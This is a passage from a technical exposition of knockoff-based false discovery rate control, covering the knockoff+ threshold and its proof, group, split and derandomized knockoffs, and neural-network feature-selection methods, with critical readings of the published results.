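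Larger values of s give more power because they make a non-null feature easier to tell from its knockoff. Barber and Candès offer two ways to choose these values. The equi-correlated choice gives every feature the same value, min(1, 2λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The semidefinite choice minimizes the sum of 1 − sⱼ over all features, subject to 0 ≤ sⱼ ≤ 1 and the eigenvalue condition. This problem is a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimization problem.

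The difference matters when only a few features are strongly correlated. Suppose that 98 features are independent of everything else and two more have a correlation of 0.99 with each other. The equi-correlated choice sets s to 0.02 for all 100 features, so one correlated pair ruins the controls for the other 98. The semidefinite choice sets s to 0.02 for the pair and 1 for the rest. Candès and colleagues note that λ tends to be extremely small when there are many features, but that the semidefinite program then takes too much computation to solve in full. They instead solve it separately for blocks of features and then shrink all the values of s by a common factor until the eigenvalue condition holds for the true Σ.

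For other distributions, Candès and colleagues prove that sampling the knockoffs one at a time produces valid knockoffs. Their procedure draws X̃₁ from the distribution of X₁ given the other features, then X̃₂ from the distribution of X₂ given the other features and X̃₁, and so on. Each step requires a new conditional distribution, which is rarely easy to compute.

### Scoring each feature against its knockoff

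The next step is to fit one model to all 2p columns, originals and knockoffs together. A common choice is the lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. If bⱼ is the coefficient of Xⱼ and b̃ⱼ that of its knockoff, the knockoff statistic is

Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|.

A large positive Wⱼ is evidence that Xⱼ is not null. In the model-X version of the method, described below, the researcher may use almost any other importance score, including scores from random forests or neural networks, and may tune the model by cross-validation. But the procedure must treat originals and knockoffs the same way. Formally, swapping Xⱼ with X̃ⱼ must reverse the sign of Wⱼ and leave every other W unchanged.

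*Error-Based Knockoffs Inference for Controlled Feature Selection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses scores that can violate the requirement about the other W's. The method replaces one feature at a time in the input to a trained model f. Wⱼ is the share of held-out samples on which replacing Xⱼ with X̃ⱼ increases the prediction error, minus one half. The paper states that these statistics are independent across null features, but this is false when f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and Y is unrelated to both features. On a sample where the prediction happens to be close to Y, replacing either feature will probably make it worse, so W₁ and W₂ are positively correlated. Each Wⱼ still gives a valid p-value on its own, since replacing a null feature increases the error on half of the samples on average. But swapping X₂ with its knockoff changes W₁, so the proof below does not cover such scores.

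### The knockoff+ threshold

The last step is to choose a cut-off. For a null feature, Wⱼ is as likely to be above t as below −t, so the number of features below −t is a cautious estimate of the number of null features above t. The knockoff+ threshold τ is the smallest t > 0, among the observed values of |Wⱼ|, for which

(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

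The method selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ τ, or none if no t qualifies. Here are 15 made-up values, sorted by size, with q = 0.2.

| Wⱼ | t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Ratio | At most 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 4.8 | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 1.00 | no |
| 4.1 | 4.1 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 | no |
| 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 = 0.33 | no |
| 3.3 | 3.3 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 | no |
| 2.9 | 2.9 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 | yes |
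| 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 | yes |
| −2.2 | 2.2 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 | no |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 | no |
| 1.7 | 1.7 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 | no |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 | no |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 | yes |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 11 | 2 | 3/11 = 0.27 | no |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | 11 | 3 | 4/11 = 0.36 | no |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 11 | 4 | 5/11 = 0.45 | no |

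The smallest qualifying t is 1.2, so knockoff+ selects ten features. As with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the ratio may rise above the target and come back down. Changing a single sign can also change the selection. If the value 1.2 were −1.2, the smallest qualifying t would be 2.5, and knockoff+ would select six features instead of ten.

### Why the bound holds

Suppose X₁ is null and we swap it with X̃₁ throughout the data. By the first condition, the joint distribution of the features and knockoffs does not change. Their relationship with Y does not change either, because Y depends on the 2p variables only through the originals (the second condition) and, since X₁ is null, does not depend on X₁ once the other originals are known. The data therefore have the same distribution before and after the swap, but the swap turns W₁ into −W₁ and leaves the other W's unchanged. The same argument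 works for any set of null features, so given the sizes of all the W's and the signs of the non-null ones, the signs of the null W's behave like independent tosses of a fair coin.

Let R be the number of features with W ≥ τ and N the number with W ≤ −τ. Let V⁺ and V⁻ count only the null features in each group. Then

FDP = V⁺/R = [(1 + N)/R] × [V⁺/(1 + N)] ≤ q × V⁺/(1 + V⁻).

The first bracket is at most q by the choice of τ, and N is at least V⁻. The remaining step is to show that the expected value of V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1.

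When t is small enough, all n null features with non-zero W count, and V⁺ is distributed like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. The expected ratio is then 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is below 1. As t rises, null features drop out one at a time, smallest |W| first. If a of the remaining null features are positive and b are negative, the next to drop out is positive with probability a/(a + b), because the signs are independent of the sizes. The ratio changes from a/(1 + b) to (a − 1)/(1 + b) if a positive one drops out and to a/b if a negative one does. When b is at least 1, the probability-weighted average of these two outcomes is still a/(1 + b). When b is 0, the ratio can only fall.

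The threshold rule scans upwards in this way and stops at the first t that qualifies. Whether it stops depends on the features already dropped and on how many positive and negative features remain, but not on which of the remaining features are positive. The optional stopping theorem implies that no rule of this kind can raise the expected ratio above its starting value, so the FDR is at most q.

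The proof does not assume that the fitted model is accurate. A lasso fitted to a strongly nonlinear relationship may miss most of the non-null features, but the bound still holds at every sample size.

The added 1 in the threshold is needed to control the FDR. Suppose that every feature is null and the 1 is left out. Half the time, the W with the largest absolute value is positive, and the ratio at that point is 0/1, so at least one feature is selected. Every selection is false, so the FDR is at least 50% for any target q. Barber and Candès show that the version without the 1, which they call the knockoff method, instead controls a modified rate, the expected value of V⁺/(R + 1/q). This rate is close to the FDR when many features are selected. For the values in the table, leaving out the 1 would lower the threshold to 0.7 and add an eleventh feature.

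### At least 1/q features or none

The added 1 also sets a minimum size for any non-empty list. The numerator of the ratio is never below 1, so the ratio can fall to q only if at least 1/q features pass. A non-empty list therefore has at least 5 features at q = 0.2, 10 at q = 0.1 and 20 at q = 0.05. More data or stronger signals do not lower this minimum.

Suppose that only three of several hundred features affect the response, all very strongly, and that q = 0.2. The three have the largest W's, but knockoff+ must select at least five features at this q, so it needs two more positive W's, which can only come from null features. The two null W's largest in magnitude are both positive a quarter of the time. In nearly all other cases the method selects nothing, and whenever it selects something, at least two-fifths of the selected features are null. The FDR is still below 20%, but the researcher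 never gets the correct list of three. Benjamini-Hochberg, by contrast, can select a single feature if its p-value is small enough. Knockoff+ has to combine evidence across features because a null W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so no single feature can provide strong evidence by itself.

*Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) introduces a calibrated version of any given knockoff procedure that is at least as powerful as the original. Power increases most when few features are selected or when the features do not allow good knockoffs. In many simulations of these cases, the calibrated procedure also had more power than Benjamini-Hochberg.

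### Fixed-X and model-X knockoffs

Barber and Candès first developed knockoffs for the classical linear model, where Y is the sum of the features weighted by βⱼ, plus normal noise. They treated the feature values as fixed numbers, so this version is called fixed-X. Candès and colleagues later treated the features as random and dropped the assumption of a linear model.

| | Fixed-X | Model-X |
|---|---|---|
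| Features | fixed numbers | independent samples from a known distribution |
| Response | linear in the features, plus normal noise of constant variance | any dependence on the features |
| Samples n and features p | n ≥ 2p, or n > p with an approximation | any n and p |
| Null hypothesis | βⱼ = 0 | Y ⊥ Xⱼ given the other features |
| Importance scores | functions of the inner products among the columns and with Y | any score with the sign-flip property |

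The fixed-X construction uses the same formula as the normal one, with a geometric twist. If X is now the n × p data matrix with columns of length 1, and Σ = XᵀX, the knockoff matrix is

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹diag(s)) + UC,

where CᵀC = 2diag(s) − diag(s)Σ⁻¹diag(s) and the p columns of U are perpendicular to one another and to all the columns of X. This takes 2p directions in an n-dimensional space, which is why n must be at least 2p. If n is between p and 2p, Barber and Candès estimate the noise level and add 2p − n artificial samples, with every feature at zero and pure noise as the response. The guarantee is then approximate. With more features than samples, the columns of X are linearly dependent and even the true coefficients are not identifiable.

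Model-X knockoffs work in that setting too, and they don't need p-values, which can be hard to obtain outside the linear model. Candès and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with 500 samples and 200 features to labels generated by fair coin tosses. The standard p-value for a coefficient was below 5% in 16.9% of the simulations, instead of the expected 5%. When 20 other features did affect the label, the p-value of a null feature was below 0.1% more than twenty times as often as it should have been. Using ten times as many samples and features hardly changed the error rates. In a British genetic study of Crohn's disease, model-X knockoffs made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis, but it isn't clear from that count how many are true.

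Knockoffs require no model of the response Y, but as *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) states, their guarantee requires the distribution of the features to be known exactly. For text or latents, the researcher has to estimate this distribution, so the swap condition holds only approximately. When Y is the output of a dense network, the bound remains valid but is nearly uninformative, because almost no feature is null.

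### Near-duplicates and group knockoffs

Strong correlation between features reduces the power of knockoffs, even when the features' distribution is known exactly. With two features whose correlation is 0.99, the equi-correlated s is 0.02, so each feature has a correlation of 0.98 with its own knockoff. If the other features determine Xⱼ completely, the swap condition forces X̃ⱼ to be the same function of them. Then X̃ⱼ = Xⱼ, and the feature can never score higher than its knockoff. This is correct, since the conditional null is true for such a feature.

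*A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs* (2024) attributes the lost power to two separate problems. The knockoffs resemble the originals too closely, and the fitted model distinguishes poorly between an important feature and a null one that nearly duplicates it. The second problem affects any test of the conditional null, whatever controls it uses.

Grouping the near-duplicates addresses both problems. *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (Dai and Barber, 2016) divides the features into groups and tests only whether each group has any effect. The symmetry between features and knockoffs then has to hold only when whole groups are swapped, not single features. A block-diagonal matrix S, with one block per group, replaces diag(s), so the knockoffs can differ much more from the originals. The rest of the method stays the same,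 with one W per group, and the same coin-toss argument bounds the expected share of selected groups that are null.

When features come in groups of five, with correlations of 0.9 inside each group and none between groups, the equi-correlated s for ordinary knockoffs is again 0.2. For group knockoffs, S can equal Σ, which makes every knockoff uncorrelated with every original feature. Dai and Barber tested this kind of design in simulations of the fixed-X method with 3,000 samples, 1,000 features and 200 groups, 20 of which had an effect. As the correlation inside the groups rose from 0 to 0.9, ordinary knockoffs lost power rapidly, while group knockoffs lost little. Both kept the group-level FDR below the target of 20%.

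Selecting a group indicates only that at least one of its features matters, not which one. The method still needs at least 1/q groups, and the researcher has to form them without looking at the response. *Refining Genetic Discoveries of Group Knockoffs via A Feature-level Filter* (2024) reports smaller sets of candidates within the correlated groups. On Alzheimer's disease data, it found variants at 89 places in the genome, about as many as the most powerful group method, with much smaller sets at each place.

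Dai and Barber also use groups for studies with several responses, treating a feature's coefficients across all the responses as one group. In their simulations with up to five responses, this generally kept the FDR at or near the target, but the FDR exceeded the target in the settings with the least power. Running knockoffs separately for each response and merging the lists failed to control the FDR. The separate runs tended to find the same true features but different false ones, so the merged list accumulated errors while counting each true discovery only once. The same problem would arise for anyone who screens features against many behaviours separately and pools the results.

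### Differences between coefficients

Sometimes the quantities of interest are combinations of coefficients. Suppose a regression gives each of ten language models its own coefficient for performance on some subject, and an auditor wants to know which models differ. There are 45 pairwise differences but only ten coefficients, so the auditor can't rewrite the regression with one free coefficient per difference and apply ordinary knockoffs.

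*Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Transformational Sparsity* (2021) introduced Split Knockoffs for this problem. For a coefficient vector β and a known matrix D, the method selects non-zero entries of Dβ, such as differences between coefficients. It treats the entries as separate unknowns that only have to stay close to Dβ, so it can build a knockoff for each one. The original method covers linear models with fixed features, and *Gold after Randomized Sand* (2025) extends it to random ones.

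*Split Group Knockoffs*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, combines this idea with grouping and proves control of the FDR over groups of transformed coefficients. It applies the method to audit how language models behave across subjects. Disagreement between models was concentrated in subjects with greater semantic and reasoning complexity. Because the response variable is the models' own behaviour, this finding concerns where their outputs differ, not which inputs or latents cause the difference. The FDR bound covers only the selection of groups, so the interpretation that the selected subjects share greater complexity needs separate evidence.

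### Lists that change with the random draw

Knockoffs are random, so two researchers with the same data and settings can select different features. One remedy is to draw the knockoffs many times and keep the features selected in most of the runs. An earlier method did this and could bound the expected number of false discoveries, but not the FDR.

Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, solved the problem with e-values. For a single run, they define

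eⱼ = p / (1 + number of features with W ≤ −τ) if Wⱼ ≥ τ, and eⱼ = 0 otherwise,

and prove that applying e-BH to these numbers gives exactly the knockoff+ list. In the example with 15 features, one W is below −τ, so each of the ten selected features has eⱼ = 15/2 = 7.5. To select ten features, e-BH requires each to reach 15/(0.2 × 10), which is also 7.5.

The expected value of eⱼ for a particular null feature may exceed 1, so these numbers are not quite e-values. But the proof above shows that their expected values add up to at most p over all the null features, and the e-BH proof requires only this bound. The bound still holds after averaging each eⱼ over any number of draws, so Ren and Barber average the eⱼ and apply e-BH at level q, which controls the FDR with no further assumptions. The runs are strongly dependent because they all use the same data, but e-BH allows any dependence.

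The individual runs need a stricter target than q. Suppose every run finds the same strong signals plus a few null features that change from run to run. After averaging, the null features have e-values near zero, so the final list is shorter than in any single run. e-BH requires larger e-values for shorter lists. If the single runs used the target q, their e-values would be just large enough for the longer lists, and the averaged procedure might select nothing. Ren and Barber recommend q/2 for the runs, which worked well in their simulations, though they leave open whether it is the best choice.

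In those simulations, with 1,000 samples, up to 800 features and a target of 10%, averaging over 50 draws greatly reduced the variation between repeated analyses of the same data. Power was similar to ordinary knockoffs for reasonably strong signals and lower for weak ones, and the FDR was well below the target. Ren and Barber also analysed resistance to an HIV drug in 1,840 virus samples with 219 mutations, repeating each method 50 times. Ordinary knockoffs selected many mutations in some repetitions but not in others. The averaged version, using 100 draws each time, selected nearly every mutation either almost always or almost never. It made fewer discoveries on average, but a comparison with known resistance mutations suggested that the extra discoveries from ordinary knockoffs were more often false.

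Averaging doesn't remove the minimum list size. A list of k features requires e-values of at least p/(qk), and no eⱼ can exceed p even after averaging, so k must still be at least 1/q. Averaging also doesn't remove the variation between data sets. When Zhao and colleagues applied ordinary model-X knockoffs to 800 simulated data sets, the FDP of individual lists was sometimes far above the target FDR.

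## Selecting the inputs of a neural network

The knockoff bound holds even if the fitted model describes the response badly, but selection then has little power. Suppose Y is the square of an input that is symmetric around zero, plus noise. The lasso gives this input a coefficient near zero, so the input's knockoff statistic is usually close to zero. A neural network can learn the square, so several methods take their importance scores from a network.

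In this section, Y is an outside label or measurement, and the null is the conditional null unless stated otherwise. The methods train new networks on the inputs and their controls together, only to score them. They therefore select inputs for their relation to the label and do not determine which inputs an existing model uses.

### DeepPINK

The obvious approach is to feed all 2p columns into a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, tried this first and found that it often had very low power. Their method, also called DeepPINK, puts an extra layer in front of the perceptron, with one unit for each input:

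Fⱼ = zⱼXⱼ + z̃ⱼX̃ⱼ.

The perceptron receives only F₁, …, Fₚ. After training, the method multiplies the weights along each path from Fⱼ to the output and adds up these products to get a number wⱼ, a measure of how strongly Fⱼ affects the output. The importance scores are Zⱼ = zⱼwⱼ for the input and Z̃ⱼ = z̃ⱼwⱼ for its knockoff, and the knockoff statistic is

Wⱼ = Zⱼ² − Z̃ⱼ² = wⱼ²(zⱼ² − z̃ⱼ²).

The sign of Wⱼ depends only on which of the weights zⱼ and z̃ⱼ is larger in absolute value. For example, if zⱼ = 0.5, z̃ⱼ = 0.1 and wⱼ = 2, then Wⱼ = 4 × (0.25 − 0.01) = 0.96. The knockoff+ threshold then selects the inputs as before.

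In a plain perceptron, an input and its knockoff have separate weights to every unit of the first hidden layer. These weights start at different random values, which probably blurs the comparison between the input and its knockoff. In DeepPINK, the two share every weight except zⱼ and z̃ⱼ.

Lu and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples with 50 to 3,000 normally distributed inputs and a target FDR of 20%. The response was either linear in 30 of the inputs or half the cube of a weighted sum of 10 inputs, plus noise. Each cell gives the FDR and then the power, averaged over 20 repetitions.

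| Inputs | DeepPINK, linear | Plain perceptron, linear | DeepPINK, cubic | Plain perceptron, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.6%, 100% | 15%, 100% | 13%, 98% | 17%, 89% |
| 200 | 4.2%, 99% | 11%, 100% | 4.2%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| 400 | 2.2%, 97% | 29%, 95% | 2.2%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| 1,000 | 2.3%, 97% | 0.7%, 40% | 6.5%, 100% | 3.7%, 16% |
| 3,000 | 4.6%, 97% | 11%, 43% | 5.1%, 100% | 4.6%, 31% |

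DeepPINK does very well here. Lu and colleagues say the plain perceptron also controls the FDR, although its rate reached 29% with 400 inputs. Twenty repetitions are too few to tell whether that was due to chance.

The cubic response is only a mild test of nonlinearity, because a straight line explains 60% of the variance of t³ when t is normal with mean zero. A response that depends on |x| would be a harder test. A network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), using two hidden units. The products of the weights along the two paths are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so wⱼ is zero for an input that the network uses heavily. FDR control still holds, but DeepPINK could miss such an input at any sample size.

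### The swap condition

The knockoff guarantee carries over to a network if the training treats each input and its knockoff alike. If we swap the columns Xⱼ and X̃ⱼ in the data and retrain with the same random numbers, their scores must swap and every other score must stay the same. Then Wⱼ changes sign and the other W's don't change, as the coin-toss proof requires.

DeepPINK meets this condition by starting zⱼ and z̃ⱼ at the same value. Swapping the columns therefore leaves Fⱼ and the network's output unchanged at the start of training. The swap exchanges the gradients for zⱼ and z̃ⱼ, so after one training step the two weights have traded values and Fⱼ is still unchanged. The same argument applies to every later step, so training produces the same network with zⱼ and z̃ⱼ exchanged. Independent random starting values would also work if both came from the same distribution, because we could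 then swap the random numbers along with the columns.

A warm start would break the condition. Suppose a researcher trains on the original inputs alone, then adds the knockoffs with weights of zero and trains a little longer. The first stage leaves every null input with some non-zero weight, because the network fits part of the noise. If the second stage is short, nearly every |zⱼ| stays above |z̃ⱼ|. With 1,000 inputs, 30 of them relevant, and no negative W's, knockoff+ selects all 1,000, and 97% of the selections are false. For the same reason, researchers can't simply attach knockoffs to a network they have already trained. They can safely stop training when the validation loss stops improving, provided the validation data include the knockoffs, because swapping the columns doesn't change that loss.

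If training satisfies the swap condition and the knockoffs are exact, the finite-sample bound applies to DeepPINK. In the simulations, Lu and colleagues built approximate knockoffs from estimated correlations among the inputs. The theorem doesn't cover approximate knockoffs, so the low error rates in the table are empirical evidence for that case.

### Scores from the regularization path

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, return to a perceptron without the paired layer. They train it on the inputs and knockoffs with a lasso-style penalty on every weight, and repeat this for many penalty strengths λ. For each weight, they record the largest λ at which it is still non-zero. An input's score zⱼ is the sum of these values over its first-layer weights. This score resembles that of Barber and Candès, which is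 the λ at which a feature enters a lasso regression.

Their one-layer filter sets Wⱼ to the larger of zⱼ and z̃ⱼ, with a plus sign if zⱼ ≥ z̃ⱼ and a minus sign otherwise. A tie therefore gets a plus sign both before and after a swap, which violates the swap condition. Ties could well occur in a small network with a coarse grid of λ values. Setting Wⱼ to zero for ties would fix this.

The multiple-layer filter also multiplies each score by the sum of the weight products along the paths to the output. A third filter trains the network ten times and keeps the inputs selected in at least half of the runs. A combined version pools the runs of the first two filters and keeps those selected in at least a quarter of the pooled runs. Liao and colleagues compared these filters with older methods on a simulated data set with 100 normally distributed inputs, 33 of them relevant, at a target false discovery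 rate of 10%.

| Method | Inputs selected | False discoveries | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined voting | 32 | 0 | 97% |
| Voting, one-layer filter | 26 | 0 | 79% |
| Voting, multiple-layer filter | 16 | 0 | 48% |
| Knockoffs for a linear model | 4 | 0 | 12% |
| DeepLINK | 4 | 0 | 12% |
| DeepPINK | 3 | 2 | 3% |

DeepLINK is a later knockoff method that uses deep learning, with applications in genomics. A single list can't establish a method's FDR, even though the last three methods look bad in the table. At a target of 10%, knockoff+ never selects fewer than ten inputs, so the runs that returned three or four must have used a threshold without the added 1, which doesn't control the FDR. Liao and colleagues also leave out the 1 in their own filters.

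There is no proof that voting controls the FDR. All ten runs use the same data and the same knockoffs, so voting reduces the randomness from training but still keeps a null input that happens to score well in this data set. In simulations with strongly skewed (gamma-distributed) inputs and a target of 10%, the FDR of the filters reached 30%. That figure is from a group of settings that can't be right as labelled, because they report false discoveries although 150, or even 200, of the 150 inputs are supposedly relevant. The highest FDR in the other settings was 29%, but the faulty figures make these results harder to trust too. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact guarantee for arbitrary distributions, and suggest that their knockoffs, which match only the covariances of the inputs, may be inadequate for skewed data.

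Liao and colleagues also applied the filters to a breast cancer data set with 569 samples and 30 inputs, at a target false discovery rate of 1%. Voting with the one-layer filter selected seven inputs, and a network using only these classified 98.25% of the tumours correctly. This accuracy is good, but an accurate model can include null inputs. Knockoff+ could not have selected anything, because at a target of 1% it must select at least 100 inputs, and the data set has only 30.

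### Mirror statistics

Other methods avoid knockoffs, and with them the need to know the distribution of the inputs. Suppose we estimate an input's coefficient twice, and call the estimates a and b. A relevant input should give two estimates with the same sign. For a null input, if the estimates are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative, the signs agree half the time. The mirror statistic

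M = |a + b| − |a − b|

is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ, and its size is twice the smaller of |a| and |b|. For a = 3 and b = 1 it is 2, and for a = 3 and b = −1 it is −2. The number of inputs with M ≤ −t then estimates the number of null inputs with M ≥ t, just as with knockoffs.

Splitting the data into two halves is the simplest way to get two independent estimates, and Dai, Lin, Xing and Liu build mirror statistics this way. Each estimate then has only half the sample behind it. *Controlling False Discovery Rate Using Gaussian Mirrors* (2019) instead gets both estimates from the full data by adding artificial noise. It replaces Xⱼ with two columns, Xⱼ + cZ and Xⱼ − cZ, where Z is standard normal noise, and takes their coefficients as a and b. Since

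a(Xⱼ + cZ) + b(Xⱼ − cZ) = (a + b)Xⱼ + (a − b)cZ,

M compares the coefficient of the input with the coefficient of the noise cZ. The method chooses c so that the two new columns are uncorrelated given the other inputs. In a linear model with normal errors, a and b are then independent, and M is exactly symmetric around zero for a null input.

The knockoff proof relies on the signs of null inputs being independent coin tosses. Gaussian mirrors only make the M of each null input symmetric about zero, so the signs of two null inputs can still be dependent, for example when the inputs are near-copies. FDR control for Gaussian mirrors is therefore asymptotic, and holds in linear models as the number of inputs grows if the M's are only weakly dependent. FDR control for data splitting is asymptotic for the same reason.

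Xing, Gui and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, extend the idea to networks. They choose c by minimizing a measure of nonlinear conditional dependence between the two noisy columns, and replace a and b with sums of weight products along the paths from each column to the output. One version trains a separate network for each input, and a faster version trains a single network on the noisy columns of all the inputs at once.

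Xing and colleagues emphasize that the method assumes nothing about the distribution of the inputs. It relies instead on the symmetry of M, which they state as a theorem only for linear models, so the evidence for networks comes from simulations. The symmetry fails if the model fits badly. For example, suppose X₁ = X₂² + noise and Y = X₂² + separate noise, where X₂ is symmetric around zero, and the model is linear. X₁ is null because it adds nothing once X₂ is known, but the linear model uses it in place of the missing X₂² term, so a and b are both positive and M is large. A knockoff of X₁ would also contain X₂² and would receive about the same credit as X₁. A network avoids the problem only to the extent that it learns the square of X₂ well.

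In simulations with 1,000 samples, 2,000 inputs, 30 of them relevant, and a target FDR of 10%, the faster version of the mirror method had a lower FDR and higher power than DeepPINK. These runs first used a third of the samples to discard unpromising inputs. With a cubic response and correlations that fade with distance, the mirror method had an FDR of 7.6% and a power of 79%, while DeepPINK had an FDR of 14.9% and a power of 32%. With a fifth-power response, the mirror method had an FDR of 9.3% and a power of 74%, while DeepPINK had an FDR of 47.7% and a power of 5%. Exact knockoffs with the knockoff+ threshold would very rarely produce an average as high as 47.7% over 20 repetitions, so one of DeepPINK's assumptions must have failed in the fifth-power comparison.

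Xing and colleagues also used real genotypes from 292 tomato plants, with simulated responses so that the relevant inputs were known. Each input takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, so normally distributed knockoffs are a poor match. The target FDR was 20%. Each cell again gives the FDR and the power.

| Inputs | Mirror, one network per input | Mirror, single network | DeepPINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.1%, 89% | 13.1%, 69% | 18.2%, 61% |
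| 500 | 15.6%, 96% | 12.9%, 59% | 20.9%, 40% |
| 1,000 | 22.9%, 94% | 28.1%, 52% | 14.5%, 49% |
| 2,000 | 29.6%, 86% | 34.7%, 58% | 24.4%, 45% |

With 2,000 inputs all three exceed the target. The mirror methods' higher power is therefore partly the result of allowing more errors.

### Surrogate variables

*Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (Song and Li, 2019) introduced SurvNet, whose controls take the least computation to generate. SurvNet shuffles all the entries of the data matrix to make as many surrogate variables as there are inputs, and trains a network on both. It scores each variable by the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to that variable. Squaring avoids the cancellation that makes DeepPINK miss a dependence on |x|. SurvNet then removes the lowest-scoring variables, continues training and repeats.

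SurvNet estimates the FDR as r₀, the number of surrogates remaining, divided by the number of inputs remaining. This assumes that about r₀ null inputs also remain. With 784 inputs and 784 surrogates, the first estimate is 784/784, or 100%. At that estimate and a target of 10%, the most aggressive setting removes (1 − 0.1/1) × 784 variables, rounded up to 706. SurvNet stops when the estimate is at or below the target, for instance when 6 surrogates and 69 inputs remain, which gives about 8.7%.

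Song and Li do not prove that this controls the FDR. In four simulations with a target FDR of 10% and 64 relevant inputs out of 784, the actual FDR was between 9.7% and 11.4%. A network can detect relevant inputs that t-tests miss. In one of the simulations, the relevant inputs had the same mean in both classes and differed only in variance, so t-tests found an average of 0.2 of the 64. SurvNet found 23, and the classification error fell from 49.4% to 0.5%.

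These results don't show whether shuffled controls work when null features are correlated with the relevant ones and hence with the response. Shuffled controls failed for Barber and Candès in that case, and none of the four simulations includes it. Three of Song and Li's simulations use independent inputs. The fourth uses images of the digit 0, whose pixels are correlated, but it assigns the images to two classes at random and then shifts 64 pixels in one class, so the other pixels remain independent of the class.

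In the fourth simulation, Song and Li also count errors under a different null, so their 10.7% is an error rate for the marginal null, not the conditional null. An unshifted pixel can help to detect a shift in its neighbour because it is informative about what the neighbour would have been without the shift. The conditional null can then be false for the unshifted pixel, but Song and Li still count its selection as a false discovery.

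### Interactions between inputs

Researchers sometimes want to know which inputs interact. Inputs i and j interact in a function f if f cannot be written as a sum of two functions, one without xᵢ and the other without xⱼ. Inputs 1 and 2 interact in x₁x₂, for instance, but not in x₁² + x₂². *DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) adds scores for pairs to DeepPINK's architecture. One kind of score combines the weights of the two inputs, and the other averages second derivatives of the output over the data. DeepROCK scores all pairs among the 2p columns, except those that match an input with its own knockoff.

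Controls are harder to find for pairs of inputs than for single inputs. A pair is null if its two inputs don't interact, even if both matter. A trained network rarely represents a sum exactly, so it is likely to contain a spurious interaction between two important inputs. A pair that includes a knockoff has at least one irrelevant column, so it tends to score lower than a null pair of important inputs. The coin-toss proof does not cover these null pairs, because it allows swaps only for inputs that are null by themselves.

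Chen and colleagues found that with the usual scores the FDR exceeded its target. They therefore divide the score of each pair by the square root of the product of the two inputs' individual scores. In simulations with ten different functions, 20,000 samples, 30 independent inputs and a target of 20%, this kept the FDR well below the target, while the uncorrected scores gave nearly perfect power but exceeded it. They do not prove that the corrected scores control the FDR, and the simulations used independent inputs, which are the easiest case.

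To choose a cut-off, DeepROCK counts the selected pairs with exactly one knockoff (A) and those with two (B). For each false pair, we expect two matching pairs of the first kind and one of the second if both inputs are irrelevant, or just one of the first kind if only one input is irrelevant. A − B therefore estimates the number of false pairs. The published formula divides A − B by all selected pairs, including those with knockoffs, which makes the estimated false discovery rate a little too low. With 20 selected pairs of original inputs, A = 3 and B = 1, the formula gives 2/24, or about 8%, instead of 2/20, or 10%.

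Chen and colleagues applied DeepROCK to 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit fly embryos to find pairs of proteins that jointly affect whether a sequence activates genes. The target false discovery rate was 10%. With the weight-based scores, DeepROCK selected 17 pairs, of which 9 were well-known interactions and 3 more appeared in a database of experimental results. Chen and colleagues explain the other five as transitive effects, where two proteins each interact with a third but not with each other. That would mean 29% of the selected pairs were false discoveries, though some of the five may be real interactions that nobody has recorded yet.

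### Nutrients, gut bacteria and body mass

Lu and colleagues used DeepPINK to look for nutrients and gut bacteria associated with body-mass index in 98 healthy volunteers. The 301 inputs were 214 nutrients and 87 genera of bacteria. At a target false discovery rate of 20%, the method selected eight nutrients and eight genera.

Nobody knows which of the 301 inputs are null, so Lu and colleagues could not compute the share of false discoveries. Instead, they searched the literature and found a supporting publication for each of the 16 selected inputs. This is weak evidence, since a published association with body mass usually doesn't account for 300 other variables. Three of the eight genera had also appeared in an earlier lasso analysis, but that analysis seems to have used the same volunteers.

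The list of selected nutrients gives some reason for doubt because it includes both phenylalanine from aspartame and aspartic acid from aspartame. Aspartame contains these two amino acids in a fixed ratio, so the two inputs should be almost exact multiples of each other. The conditional null is then true, or very nearly true, for both, and neither should stand out if the knockoffs are exact. Lu and colleagues had to estimate the dependence among 301 inputs from 98 people, and errors in that estimate could explain why DeepPINK selected both.

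## When the distribution of the features is estimated

The knockoff proof requires the exact joint distribution of the features, which is almost never known outside designed experiments. Researchers therefore estimate it from the study's own samples or from extra unlabeled samples, and build knockoffs from the estimate. A null feature and its knockoff are then no longer fully interchangeable, and the signs of the null W's are no longer fair coin tosses. As before, Y is an outside label or measurement, and the null is the conditional null.

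### How far the FDR can rise

Let Pⱼ be the true distribution of Xⱼ given the other features, and Qⱼ the distribution that the researcher assumes. Barber, Candès and Samworth, in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, measure the error for each feature by

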